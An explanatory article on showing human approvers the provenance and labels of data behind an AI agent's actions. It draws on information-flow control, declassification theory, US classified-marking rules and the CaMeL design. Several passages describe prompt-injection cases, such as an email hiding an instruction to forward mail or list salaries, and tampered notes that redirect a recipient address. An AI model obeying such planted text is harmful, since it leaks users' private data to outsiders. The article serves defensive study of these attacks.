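# Human review of AI agent data provenance: showing approvers where data came from and how it is labelled

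## Labels, lineage and declassification

Human review of AI agent data provenance means showing a person, before an AI agent acts, where the data behind the action came from and what restrictions apply to it. The agent's software asks this person, the approver, to allow or refuse the action. Sending an email or sharing a file, for example, may disclose private material to people who have no right to it. Approvers usually see the proposed action but little about where its data came from, which is a problem when a file with an unremarkable name contains figures from a document that nobody meant to share.

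An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as writing text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as a loop. Software sends the model the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools, which are ordinary functions such as reading an inbox or sending a message. The model returns either text for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run one of those functions with arguments the model has chosen. The software runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model produces a final answer. Because the model executes nothing itself, every tool call passes through conventional code, which can apply a rule or stop to ask someone before running the function.

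Tool results enter the same conversation as the user's instructions, which exposes the agent to prompt injection, where someone plants text in material the agent will read in order to redirect it. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to send a manager a summary of recent project emails, and one of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. Training the model to resist such text, or filtering the text out, works some of the time. Developers often add approval prompts as well, but these can give attackers a person to deceive and can tire approvers, who may then rubber-stamp requests without looking at what they cover.

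Information-flow control is an older method, with theory dating from the 1970s, and it offers firmer guarantees. It attaches labels to data, carries them over to everything derived from that data, and checks them before an action. Recent designs apply it to language-model agents. CaMeL traces each value back to its sources, and Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built agents that use labels. Strict enforcement would block much legitimate work, so practical systems need a way to make exceptions, and an exception is a natural point to ask a person.

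In an invented example, Ana asks her agent to write to a supplier about next year's order. The agent drafts a memo from a budget summary in Ana's folder and the supplier's latest email. Some weeks earlier, the agent had produced that summary from a published company price list and Ben's payroll sheet, which only Ana and Ben may read. Ana does not remember this. The agent now asks her whether it may send the memo to the supplier.

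### Two labels and how they combine

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data. The simplest version has two values, secret and public. A more useful version is a set of readers: {Ana, Ben} for the payroll sheet, {Ana, Supplier} for the email, everyone for the price list. An integrity label records whether the data's source is trusted or could be under an outsider's control. The supplier's email is untrusted even if Ana trusts the supplier, because she doesn't control its contents.

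When an agent makes something new out of labelled data, the new item needs labels too. Only people who could read every source may read the result, so its reader set is the intersection of the sources' reader sets. For the memo, that is {Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, Supplier} = {Ana}. One untrusted source makes the result untrusted.

| Item | Immediate inputs | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
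| Payroll sheet | none (original) | Ana, Ben | yes |
| Price list | none (original) | everyone | yes |
| Budget summary | payroll sheet, price list | Ana, Ben | yes |
| Supplier's email | none (original) | Ana, Supplier | no |
| Memo | budget summary, email | Ana | no |

Both rules are instances of one operation, the join. The notation ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that data labelled ℓ₁ may flow to a place labelled ℓ₂, which holds when ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive as ℓ₁. The join of two labels, ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A set of labels with such an order and such joins is roughly a lattice. For reader sets, fewer readers means more restriction, so the join is the intersection. For integrity, trusted ⊑ untrusted, so joining trusted and untrusted gives untrusted. Pairing the two kinds of label gives a product lattice, with public, trusted data at the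 bottom and secret, untrusted data at the top. Data may move up freely, but any move down is an exception. A join doesn't depend on the order or grouping of its inputs, so passing data through ten intermediate files leaves every restriction in place.

Integrity labels can also be more detailed than "trusted" or "untrusted". Costa and colleagues describe a version in which each item's label is the set of people who could have written to it, and combining items takes the union of their sets. This version would probably be more useful to an approver, because "the supplier could have influenced this" is easier to act on than "untrusted".

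These labels describe a worst case. Nobody can yet say in general which parts of a conversation influenced a given sentence from a language model, so Costa and colleagues give the model's output the join of everything in its input. The memo therefore inherits Ben's restriction even if it contains nothing about pay. (They point to more permissive methods, which look for the messages that actually mattered and regenerate the answer from those alone.)

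The opposite error is also possible. Suppose Ana's agent sends a blank order form to the supplier only when payroll leaves room in the budget. The form contains no payroll data, but its arrival reveals something about payroll. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. Costa and colleagues' system restricts direct flows of data but doesn't guarantee protection against implicit ones. They argue that blocking implicit flows would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

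### Tracing the memo back to its sources

The label {Ana} on the memo is correct, and it is not much help to Ana. It excludes the supplier without giving a reason. For the reason she needs the memo's lineage, the record of every input behind an item, including the inputs of those inputs, back to the original sources. The definition is recursive. If z has immediate inputs x₁, …, xₖ, then

L(z) = {z} ∪ L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₖ),

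and an original, having no inputs, has only itself in its lineage. Working upward from the originals:

- L(payroll sheet) = {payroll sheet}
- L(price list) = {price list}
- L(budget summary) = {budget summary, payroll sheet, price list}
- L(email) = {email}
- L(memo) = {memo, budget summary, payroll sheet, price list, email}

An approval prompt might instead list only the memo's immediate inputs, the budget summary and the email. The summary is Ana's own file and the supplier wrote the email, so neither looks wrong to send. The payroll sheet does not appear because it is one step further back.

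Database researchers faced the same problem before agents existed. In *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses*, Cui and Widom defined it as finding the set of source items that produced a given item in a warehouse, a store of tables computed from other databases. An agent's summary is harder to trace than a warehouse item, because the summary is produced inside a model rather than by a query whose steps can be analysed. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, handle this cautiously. When an agent writes a new file, their tracker keeps the ancestry of all the inputs it observed, without assuming that the agent copied something from each one. So "Payroll sheet" in the memo's lineage means that payroll data could have shaped the memo, and Ana must still check whether it did.

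Searching the memo for Ben's figures would be a poor substitute, because the summary might give only a total, or the model might have written that staff costs rose by a tenth. *Cordon* (2026), a design for agents that use tools, counts summarizing, decoding and any other influence as a link in the lineage, so a result can still derive from a secret when no literal trace of the secret remains. In its example, which has the same structure as Ana's, the decision about a chat message depends on the whole path from a log containing a secret, through a summary of the log, to the message based on that summary.

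*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) compared lineage written by the models themselves with lineage recorded by the runtime, the software that executes the agents' steps. In development tests, the models' lineage was complete in 69 percent of cases and the runtime's in all of them. The runtime stored only each item's immediate parent and a few other fields. Storing one level is therefore enough, as long as the chain of parents is traced before an approver sees the result.

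Even a good recorder can miss where data came from. If Ana had typed the budget summary by hand while looking at the payroll sheet, the agent's software would have recorded a file with no inputs, and the trace would stop there as if the summary were an original. Hossain and colleagues' monitor returns one of three verdicts on a proposed action (allowed, violation or unknown). It reserves "unknown" for incomplete lineage, so that an action is not treated as safe just because evidence is missing. That helps when the monitor can detect the gap, but it may have no way to do so for the hand-typed summary.

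Agent developers also use "lineage" for records with other purposes. *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (2026) distinguishes records of the text that led to a model's response, the computation that ran, and the lasting files that a process produced, consumed or replaced. An approver mostly needs the record of files. If Ben corrects the payroll sheet after the agent has made the summary, that record also shows which later documents use the old numbers.

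### Whose consent a release needs

Sending Ana's memo would show it to someone its label excludes. In computer security, a deliberate decision to allow such a release is called declassification, even when the data isn't a government record.

Traditional systems gave the power to declassify to a central authority that everyone had to trust. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, replaced this with ownership. In their decentralized label model a label is a set of policies, each written "owner: readers", and a person may read the data only if every policy allows it. Assume that Ben owns the payroll sheet and the supplier owns its email. The payroll sheet then has the label {Ben: Ana, Ben} and the email has {Supplier: Ana, Supplier}. Combining data means taking all the policies together, so the memo's label is

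{Ben: Ana, Ben; Supplier: Ana, Supplier}.

As before, Ana is the only person on both lists, but the label still shows who imposed which restriction. The plain reader set {Ana} does not show this, which is why Myers and Liskov keep a separate reader list for each owner.

Each owner may relax only their own policy. If Ben adds the supplier to his list, the label becomes {Ben: Ana, Ben, Supplier; Supplier: Ana, Supplier}. The supplier is then on both lists, so the memo may go to the supplier. Ana may read the memo, but she owns none of its policies, so she cannot add readers. The approval prompt therefore needs to go to Ben, not only to Ana.

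Formally, label L₁ may become L₂ if L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ L_A, where L_A contains a policy with an empty reader list for each person whose authority backs the change. This means every policy in L₁ must be matched by a policy in L₂ ⊔ L_A that is at least as strict and is owned by the same person or someone entitled to act for that person. With Ben's authority, L_A is {Ben: }, which matches Ben's old policy, so L₂ can weaken it. Ana's authority gives only {Ana: }, which does not match Ben's policy, so she cannot approve the change unless she is entitled to act for him. Her approval would be enough if the company had formally given her that power, perhaps as his manager.

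The rule also means that Ben may not read the memo, even though it draws on his own payroll sheet, because the supplier's policy leaves him out. Three years later, Myers and Liskov gave a stronger example in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*. Bob gives his tax data to a program that also uses a tax firm's private database. The intermediate results are labelled {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}, so no one may read them. Just before the finished form goes back to Bob, a small routine, the only part of the program that needs the firm's authority, removes the firm's policy and leaves {Bob: Bob}.

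In the 1997 paper's medical study, a trusted extractor abridges patients' records and relaxes the patients' restriction at that moment, on the abridged version only. The equivalent for Ana would be to ask Ben when the agent makes the budget summary, because he can then see precisely which payroll facts survive in it. If he were asked weeks later, he would be judging a memo to a supplier he may never have dealt with.

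### Whether the email shaped the release

Suppose Ben agrees. The supplier's email was also an input to the memo, so it may have influenced what he agreed to. Zdancewic notes in a research statement that checking authority is not enough when untrusted information is present, because that information can cause unintended releases. To prevent this, *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced the rule that untrusted data must not influence whether anything is declassified or what is declassified.

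Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006), in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate the rule with a very short program:

`if x then y := declassify(z)`

Here z is secret and y is public. An attacker who can change x controls whether the release happens, and one who can change z, for instance by having another secret copied into it, controls what is released. The release is robust only if the attacker can do neither. Equivalently, an attacker who tampers with the system must learn no more than one who only watches it.

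Both routes are possible in Ana's case. The supplier might ask in the email for the company's staffing costs by Friday, and the agent might include them only because of that request. Or the email might contain a hidden instruction to list each employee's pay. An approver can test for this by imagining that the supplier had written a different email. If the memo would then have disclosed different payroll facts, the release is not robust.

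The strict form of the rule is very hard for the memo to pass, because the memo is a reply and depends on the message it answers. Myers and colleagues concede that many systems are acceptable without being strictly robust, and their remedy is endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. Endorsement is easy to confuse with declassification. When Ben declassifies the memo, its readers change from {Ana} to {Ana, Supplier}, but it remains untrusted. A memo drafted from the email becomes trusted if Ana endorses the email, but Ana is still its only reader. A system that checks both labels before sending would therefore need both Ben's declassification and Ana's endorsement.

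Endorsement leaves a weaker guarantee, which Myers and colleagues call qualified robustness. It treats an endorsed value as if it could have been anything. If Ana endorses the whole email, she gives up protection against whatever it contains. She gives up much less by endorsing a single fact from it, such as the quantity the supplier wants confirmed.

A later paper, *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017), forbids endorsing information that its provider could not have read, a rule called transparent endorsement. It describes a sealed-bid auction in which Bob submits "Alice's bid plus one" without seeing Alice's bid. The auctioneer endorses this as Bob's own choice, and Bob wins at the lowest possible price. Under the rule, Ana may endorse the email, because the supplier could read it, but not the finished memo, which the supplier has influenced and cannot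 read. She therefore has to endorse the email before it mixes with payroll data.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents, adds a condition it calls robust endorsement: untrusted data should not determine whether an endorsement takes place. Otherwise, one endorsement could lead to another in a cascade. For example, an email that Ana has endorsed might contain a claim that the attached spreadsheet is safe, and the agent might endorse the spreadsheet on that basis. The paper proposes marking every endorsed value so that it cannot be endorsed again. So far this is a programming practice, without a precise account of what it guarantees.

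### What, who, where and when

Neither ownership nor robustness limits what information is released. Robust declassification treats any leak as intended unless an attacker could have affected it. If Ben consented and the email had no influence, a memo listing every salary in the company would pass. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands (2009) sort the field's many definitions by what information a system releases, who releases it, where in the system the release happens, and when. They place both the decentralized label model and robust declassification under "who".

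For "what", they describe a release by which secrets the recipient still cannot tell apart. Suppose three employees earn 40, 50 and 60 thousand, and the memo gives only the total of 150. The supplier cannot tell this payroll from one of 30, 50 and 70, because both would produce the same memo. With the full sheet, the supplier could. This gives "only the total" an exact meaning, and it also shows how totals can reveal an individual salary. If a later memo gives 205 after one new hire, with the other salaries unchanged, the supplier can work out that the new employee earns 55.

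Sabelfeld and Sands make a similar point with credit cards. A shop's policy allows the release of four digits of a card number for each purchase but doesn't specify who chooses them. An attacker can ask for different digits each time and assemble the whole number. A limit on each release is weak if the recipient can influence what is released, and Ana's supplier could do so by sending another email next week.

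"Where" can mean a place in the program or a route between levels of secrecy. If Ben agrees that payroll data may leave only through the routine that computes totals, he has not consented to a memo drawn from the sheet by any other path. "When" often ties a release to an event. Their example is a software key that may be released once payment has arrived, and Ana's might be a budget figure that the supplier may see after signing the contract.

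They also propose some sanity checks for any definition of safe release. One, non-occlusion, requires that a permitted release not hide other leaks, and qualified robustness fails it. A similar failure can occur at the approval prompt. If Ben agrees to release the total, and the same memo mentions that one employee is on long-term leave, his approval should not cover the second fact. But if the prompt only lets him send or withhold the whole memo, he can't approve the total alone.

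*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) shows how approval could be narrower. In its agent design, each release states what is released, where it may flow and under whose authority. The paper calls the code that handles releases a declassifier, though the older term for much of its work is endorsement. The code checks a value proposed by a model and approves it for one particular field. It can approve a date range or a choice from a fixed list, but not free text. The delivery week in the supplier's email could therefore go into an order form, while the paragraph explaining it would remain untrusted data.

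## Classified documents: how people trace sources and approve release

For decades, people in the United States government have done by hand much of what a lineage display would do for an agent's approver. They mark each classified document with its classification level and the sources of its classified information, and other people later use those marks to decide what the public may read. The binding rules are in the eCFR's *Classified National Security Information* (2010; 32 CFR Part 2001). Audits of how well people follow these rules give some evidence of how hard the job is.

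Information first becomes classified through an original classification decision. An official with special authority judges that releasing the information could damage national security and rates it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how serious the damage would be. Few people hold this authority. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 such delegations in the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system. Other people with a security clearance generally classify only derivatively, which means they reuse or summarize information that is already classified and carry its markings forward. In the office's *Report to the President 2004*, agencies counted 351,150 original decisions and 15,294,087 derivative ones, or about 44 derivative decisions for each original one.

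### A mark on every paragraph

Part 2001 requires a mark in front of every portion of a document. A portion is usually a paragraph, but titles, tables and bullet points count too. The marks are (TS), (S), (C) and, for unclassified material, (U). The document's overall marking is the highest mark on any portion, which is the join of the portions' labels.

Each paragraph keeps its own classification mark, so a reviewer can release an unclassified paragraph even when the one beside it is Secret. Costa and colleagues' agents cannot divide a model's output this way. The government's rules rely on the human writer knowing which sources shaped each portion, which seems reasonable for a copied paragraph but less so for a conclusion an analyst reaches after a week of reading secret reports.

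The rules also say that an official may classify a compilation even though every portion in it is marked (U). For example, ten supply schedules might each be harmless but together reveal where troops are going. A document classified this way must explain when the parts become secret together. Software that only computed joins would release the compilation, because a join of public labels is always public.

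### One paragraph, two documents later

Suppose that in 2020 an Air Force official decides that the range of a coastal radar is Secret until 2030, and says so in a report. In 2022 a Navy analyst writes an assessment that draws on this report and on a State Department cable about a port agreement, which is Secret until 2038. One paragraph of the assessment gives the radar's range. In 2024 a Defense Department staff member copies that paragraph, and nothing else, into a briefing. Under Part 2001 the four documents would carry these lines:

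| Document | Classified By | Derived From | Reason | Declassify On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar report, 2020 | Air Force official | none (original) | 1.4(g), capabilities of systems | 2030 |
| Cable, 2018 | State Department official | none (original) | 1.4(d), foreign relations | 2038 |
| Assessment, 2022 | Navy analyst | Multiple Sources, with a list attached | none | 2038 |
| Briefing, 2024 | Defense staff member | the assessment | none | 2038 |

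The paragraph is marked (S) in all three documents where it appears, so its level survives the copying, but much of the explanation is lost. The "Classified By" line on the briefing names the person who copied the secret, and under the rules a derivative document does not repeat the original reason for classification. The "Derived From" line names only the assessment. A reader who wants the original decision must obtain the assessment, find the attached list, and work out which of its two sources mentioned the radar. The rules require a list of sources for the whole document, but the writer does not have to match paragraphs to sources.

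The declassification date has also moved later. A document with several sources takes the longest duration among them, so the assessment stays secret until 2038, and the briefing inherits that date. The radar's range therefore stays secret in the briefing for eight years longer than the Air Force official intended, because of a cable that has nothing to do with radar. Someone could notice this from the full lineage, but not from the list of immediate sources, which has only one entry.

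For electronic records, Part 2001 also requires markings that keep each decision traceable to the original authority. A system that cannot do this must warn users not to use the information as a source for new classified documents. The same ban applies to documents whose agency has a waiver from marking each portion, and to wikis and blogs that lack proper markings. This is stricter than Hossain and colleagues' "unknown" verdict, which comes when an agent proposes an action, because here a gap in the record stops people from using the document as a source at all.

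### What a reviewer consults

Someone deciding whether to release the briefing would begin with its declassification date. The briefing stops being classified on that date unless an authority extends it. Part 2001's rules also declassify records of permanent value by the end of the 25th year after their origin, with some delays and exceptions. To keep information classified longer, an agency needs one of nine exemptions, which cover things such as the identity of a human intelligence source, information that would help build weapons of mass destruction, and war plans still in effect.

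Declassification guides make the exemptions specific. A guide must state precisely which information the agency wants to protect, and it may not exempt a whole type of document. The agency must review the guide at least every five years. A reviewer can thus compare a line of text with a written list of protected facts, which is much easier than judging without a list whether the line is sensitive. Ana has no such guide when her agent asks about the memo. Ben could write her a short guide saying, for instance, that annual payroll totals may go to suppliers but individual salaries may not.

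An agency can't use its own guide to decide whether another agency's information should stay secret. The reviewer must identify records containing information that came from another agency and that an exemption might cover, so that the other agency can decide. This resembles the rule that only Ben can relax Ben's restriction. The briefing cites a Navy assessment, but the radar secret belongs to the Air Force, so a reviewer who relied on the short "Derived From" line would ask the wrong service.

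Reviewers also refer a record to any agency whose interests or activities would be affected by its disclosure, even if that agency supplied none of the information. A lineage record could not produce a list of these agencies, because the list depends on the consequences of the release. Reviewers therefore receive periodic training in recognizing other agencies' interests. They attach a standard form to each record that needs referral, and the National Declassification Center notifies the agencies concerned and tracks their responses.

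Some of these requests have a default answer. If an agency's own central records facility makes the referral and the receiving agency never gives a final decision, the record becomes declassified up to three years after the notice. That may be acceptable for secrets that are 25 years old, but an agent would take a much larger risk if it treated Ben's silence as consent to release this year's payroll.

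Members of the public can also ask for a particular record. The agency reviews it line by line and should decide within a year. It releases the parts that still make sense on their own and gives a specific reason for each deletion, a form of partial approval that Ben lacked.

### When the sources are secret from the approver

A reviewer needs clearance for the sources because the decision depends on what they contain. For example, only someone who knows a radar's range can tell whether a sentence saying that it "covers the strait" reveals that range. The guides are also sensitive, because a precise list of protected facts can itself reveal secrets. Under the declassification rules, agencies are expected to share their guidance with "appropriately cleared individuals of other agencies".

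Even the name of a source can be secret. Part 2001 addresses this most explicitly for information from foreign governments. Normally the document names the country. If the country's identity must stay hidden, the document is marked only as containing foreign government information, and a separate record identifies the country for later reviewers. If the foreign origin itself must stay secret, writers must mark the document as though it were wholly American, which makes its visible provenance deliberately false.

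A lineage display for agents could leak in the same way. Suppose the agent asked a colleague of Ana's to approve sending the memo, and the prompt listed "Payroll sheet, proposed redundancies". A colleague with no access to Ben's folder would learn about the proposed redundancies before deciding anything. Each entry in the display therefore needs its own confidentiality label, covering its title as well as its contents. Software could replace a forbidden entry with "a restricted file owned by Ben", although sometimes the owner's name would give too much away. The colleague still could not judge whether the memo was safe to send, so it would usually be better to send the request to someone who is allowed to read the sources.

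### Backlogs and mistakes

The Information Security Oversight Office inspected five agencies in fiscal 2024 and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent of the 161 classified documents it examined. The most common problem was a document that cited "multiple sources" but had no source list. With the same gap, a reader of the radar briefing could not trace its sources. The sample is small, and four of the five agencies mainly used information that other agencies had classified, so the figure may not hold for the government as a whole. It also measures faulty markings, which do not necessarily lead to a wrong release.

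The office also found faults in eight of the nine classification guides it reviewed. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much of the decision to the person using the guide. At one agency with a compliant guide, none of the employees inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed.

Most evidence about mistaken releases concerns nuclear secrets. The Department of Energy controls two categories of them. Restricted Data covers subjects such as weapon design, and Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name, mostly covers military use. The department searched records that other agencies had already declassified and the National Archives had opened to the public. The figures below come from the department's seventh and twelfth reports to Congress and from the *Nineteenth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted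 Data* (2005), which the Federation of American Scientists summarized in *Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Nuclear Info* (2006).

| Report | Public pages examined | Pages with nuclear secrets | Rate per million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | about 2 million | 94 | about 47 |
| Twelfth | about 1.28 million | 574 | about 450 |
| Nineteenth | more than 150,000 | 115 | under 770 |

These rates could look low even if reviewers missed many nuclear secrets, because most of the pages probably never contained any. Judging how good the reviewers were would require knowing how many secret pages they correctly held back, but the reports give only the number that got through. The rising rate also doesn't show that reviewers became worse, because each report covers a different batch of records.

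According to the Federation of American Scientists, the most common mistaken release concerned the locations of old nuclear weapons depots, which a reviewer without nuclear training might take for ordinary military history. Government Executive's *Energy Department reports on releases of nuclear information* (2002) quotes the Energy Department's view that improper markings "may have contributed" to releases by the State and Defense departments between 1995 and 1998.

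Reviewers also withhold too much, or take too long. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board objects that a 7,000-word summary of intelligence reporting before the attacks of September 11, 2001 is still secret, against the wishes of the commission that investigated them. Part of the problem is the number of records to review. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports a Defense Department backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. The entire government had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time declassification staff in fiscal 2024. If all of them worked only on that backlog, each would have about 100,000 pages to read.

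### AI in the classified system

The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (March 2026) covers the use of AI with classified information and with controlled unclassified information, which law or policy protects even though it is not classified. The notice forbids agency staff to enter either kind into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment that does not meet the standards for protecting that information. On other AI systems, all existing access and handling rules apply. The notice also advises agencies to involve their information, security and classification staff before allowing such data on a system, and to update their policies.

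The notice also describes "asymmetric" systems, which take in outside material but do not pass a user's information back out. This protects confidentiality but does little to protect integrity, because outside text can still carry a prompt injection. The notice sets no special procedure for tracing or marking what an AI system writes, so staff would have to apply the ordinary rules for derivative documents, including the source list that human writers often omit. Software may well be more reliable here, since a runtime can record each input automatically.

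The Defense Department has paid for tests of software that helps declassification reviewers. ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland, described the work in a June 2024 briefing. Its proposed process first checks a document for markings, then looks for other agencies' interests and for unmarked nuclear or intelligence secrets. Software can apply simple exemptions automatically, for example by checking for forbidden words. A person would always review the others, with software supplying context.

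One of the tools highlights passages that may fall under an exemption, and a reviewer who points at a passage sees why the software highlighted it. In the demonstration, which used unclassified material about the Vietnam War, the tool searched for mentions of Agent Orange or napalm for one exemption. ARLIS contrasted this with a State Department model that gives each cable a score. A score of 0.9 marks the cable as exempt, 0.1 marks it for declassification, and uncertain cases in between go to further review. The laboratory wanted to add the likely exemption to those cases, so that the reviewer would have both a score and a reason to check. The briefing includes no measure of whether reviewers made better decisions with these tools. By May 2025 the laboratory was testing models on real data, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board.

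A larger change began in October 2026, when the deputy defense secretary ordered a pilot of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported its rollout the following month. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, Lawrence reports. That could repair the broken trail in the radar example, because a briefing could cite the 2020 decision directly. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that such a system might also misclassify information faster, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from separate releases.

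### Where the comparison with agents fails

Reviewers in this system have a year to answer a request for a record, and LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) finds that most appeals to the interagency panel take many years. An agent's prompt, by contrast, interrupts a task already under way, and the approver may have to respond within seconds or minutes for the answer to be useful. The approver may also already be tired of such prompts.

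Declassification reviewers also have training and written guides, and they usually have no stake in the document. An agent, by contrast, often asks its own user, who wants the task finished and may know little about how the agent assembled the data. If Ana saw a complete lineage, she would learn about the payroll sheet, but she would still not be a disinterested judge of whether to send the memo, because she wants her order to go through.

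The markings in Part 2001 also include no integrity label. They show who may read a paragraph, but not whether an outsider influenced its content. Members of the public have some influence over releases because they choose which records to request, and so what the agency will review. But a requester cannot rewrite the record or the guide, whereas the supplier's email can influence both Ana's memo and the agent's description of it.

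## CaMeL: tracing each value back to its sources

CaMeL limits the supplier's influence by keeping the email away from the model that decides what the agent does. It also tracks where each value in a task came from. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. It extends Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models.

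### From a request to an approval prompt

The first model, the planner, reads the user's request and never sees what the tools return. It writes the task as a program in a restricted form of Python. The second model, the reader, handles untrusted text but has no tools. The program calls it like a function, for instance to extract a date or draft a paragraph. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores each result in a variable. For Ana's request the program might be:

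```
summary = read_file("budget summary")
email = latest_email(sender="supplier")
memo = ask_reader("Draft a reply about next year's order", summary, email)
send_email(to="supplier", body=memo)
```

A hidden instruction in the email can change the text of `memo`, but it can't add a fifth line to the program, because the planner finished writing the program before any model processed the email.

A program fixed in advance can still act on bad data. In Willison's example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Someone who tampered with the notes could make the model that reads them return a different address, and a correct program would then send the document to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main tags as the value's sources and its permitted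 readers.

| Value | Direct inputs | All sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `summary` | a file | budget summary | Ana, Ben |
| `email` | a message | supplier's email | Ana, Supplier |
| `memo` | `summary`, `email` | budget summary, supplier's email | Ana |
| `"supplier"` (the recipient) | the program | Ana's request | everyone |

Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter calls a policy, an ordinary Python function that examines the proposed call, its arguments and their tags. The policy works backward through everything each argument was computed from, as in the definition of lineage, because the tags on the argument's direct inputs are not enough. For a value v, this gives S(v), the set of all its sources, and R(v), the set of people allowed by every reader limit along the way.

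Suppose the policy allows an email only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source and the recipient may read the body. The address meets the first condition because Ana supplied it, but the policy still doesn't allow the email because R(`memo`) is {Ana}, which doesn't include the recipient.

The software can then refuse the action or ask the user. In Willison's account, an agent could write to known, trusted addresses without a prompt and ask the user about unfamiliar ones. A reader check like the one above would also stop a message to a familiar address if its owner isn't allowed to read the data. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, a CaMeL policy returns a reason with its decision, so a prompt could show Ana that reason beside the sources of `memo`. She would then see that the supplier is excluded because of the budget summary.

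She might still not learn about the payroll sheet, because the tags belong to variables in a running program and the payroll data entered the summary weeks ago, in a different run. The trace reaches the payroll sheet only if the earlier run saved its tags with the file and the file tool restores them. A tool that checked only the file's sharing settings could return the right list of readers without showing where the file's data came from.

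In a passage that Willison quotes, Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain CaMeL's policies, and that declassification and "user fatigue" make it hard to balance security with a good user experience. Such fatigue leads to rubber-stamp approval. The policy checks also stop a lot of ordinary work. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, turning them on halved CaMeL's success on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in the material an agent reads. A person could recover some of that work by approving the stopped calls, but this would mean more prompts.

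CaMeL checks each policy when a call is about to run, so a request for approval may come at the end of a long task. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any tool runs. In one of their examples, a security team must approve disconnecting a computer from the network. If the program has no approval step, their checker finds the path that breaks the rule, and the planner can try to repair it. Rules that depend on actual values or reader lists still can't be checked until the call is about to run, so Ana's memo would still stop at the last line.

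### Data that decides whether something happens

The blank order form from earlier, which the agent sends only when payroll leaves room in the budget, needs another rule. In code:

```
if money_left > 10000:
    send_email(to="supplier", body=blank_form)
```

The sources of `blank_form` include no payroll data, because payroll affected only whether the email was sent, which programmers call control dependence. CaMeL's stricter mode adds the condition's tags to what happens inside the branch. The policy is then applied to S(`blank_form`) ∪ S(`money_left`), and only Ana and Ben are allowed readers, so sending the supplier even a blank form requires an exception.

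*The LLMbda Calculus* points out that this protection is incomplete. CaMeL blocks a send inside a branch chosen by secret data, but it raises the labels of variables only on the branch that runs, and the branch that doesn't run can also carry information.

Control dependence also needs different wording on an approver's screen. If the prompt listed the payroll sheet as a source of the form, Ana might search the form for salaries, find none and dismiss the warning. If the prompt instead labelled the sheet "Used to decide whether to send this", she would know to consider how the sheet affected the decision to send the form.

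### Three meanings of "every input"

Suppose the agent reads the price list, the budget summary and the supplier's email in one task. It passes the budget summary and the email to the reader, which drafts a memo that only confirms a delivery week. The memo's inputs could defensibly be listed in at least three ways.

| What counts as an input | Inputs to this memo | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
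| Everything in the agent's context | price list, budget summary, email | Ana |
| Everything that went into computing the value | budget summary, email | Ana |
| Only what influenced the output | email | Ana, Supplier |

The first list comes from a context label, which is one combined label for everything the agent's model has read so far in a task. This is the simplest approach for agents like those of Costa and colleagues. It leaves out nothing the model has read, but a file that the agent opened and ignored counts as much as one it copied.

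CaMeL produces the second list. It can leave out the price list because the program never passed that file to the reader. How much this helps depends on the program. If the program gives the reader two documents in a single call, CaMeL can't determine which of them shaped the answer, so it counts both as sources. A planner that made separate calls for the delivery week and the budget would give Ana a more useful trace.

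The third list is closest to what most people would mean by "where did this come from?", but it is also the hardest to produce because logs don't record influence.

### When labels only accumulate

Joining labels can only add restrictions. After an agent reads a private file and an outside email, its context is labelled both secret and untrusted, and reading harmless files afterwards does not change that. Security researchers call this buildup of restrictions label creep, and it spreads to later tasks if the agent saves its output and reads it again.

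It can happen quickly. If each item has a one in ten chance of being confidential, independently of the others, the chance that an agent has read no confidential item after n items is 0.9ⁿ, or about 12 percent after 20 items and half a percent after 50. The chance of having read no untrusted item falls in the same way. If labels are sets of permitted readers, the intersection of those sets may eventually be empty.

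The approver then sees the same warning on every request. A memo that confirms a delivery week and a memo that lists every salary would both appear as "secret, untrusted", perhaps with the same twenty files listed underneath. Both warnings would be correct, but Ana couldn't tell which request needed her attention. Value-level tracing delays this problem, because a value computed from one public file stays public whatever else the agent has read. It doesn't prevent the problem when tasks keep combining the same private summaries with outside mail.

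### Redrafting from fewer documents

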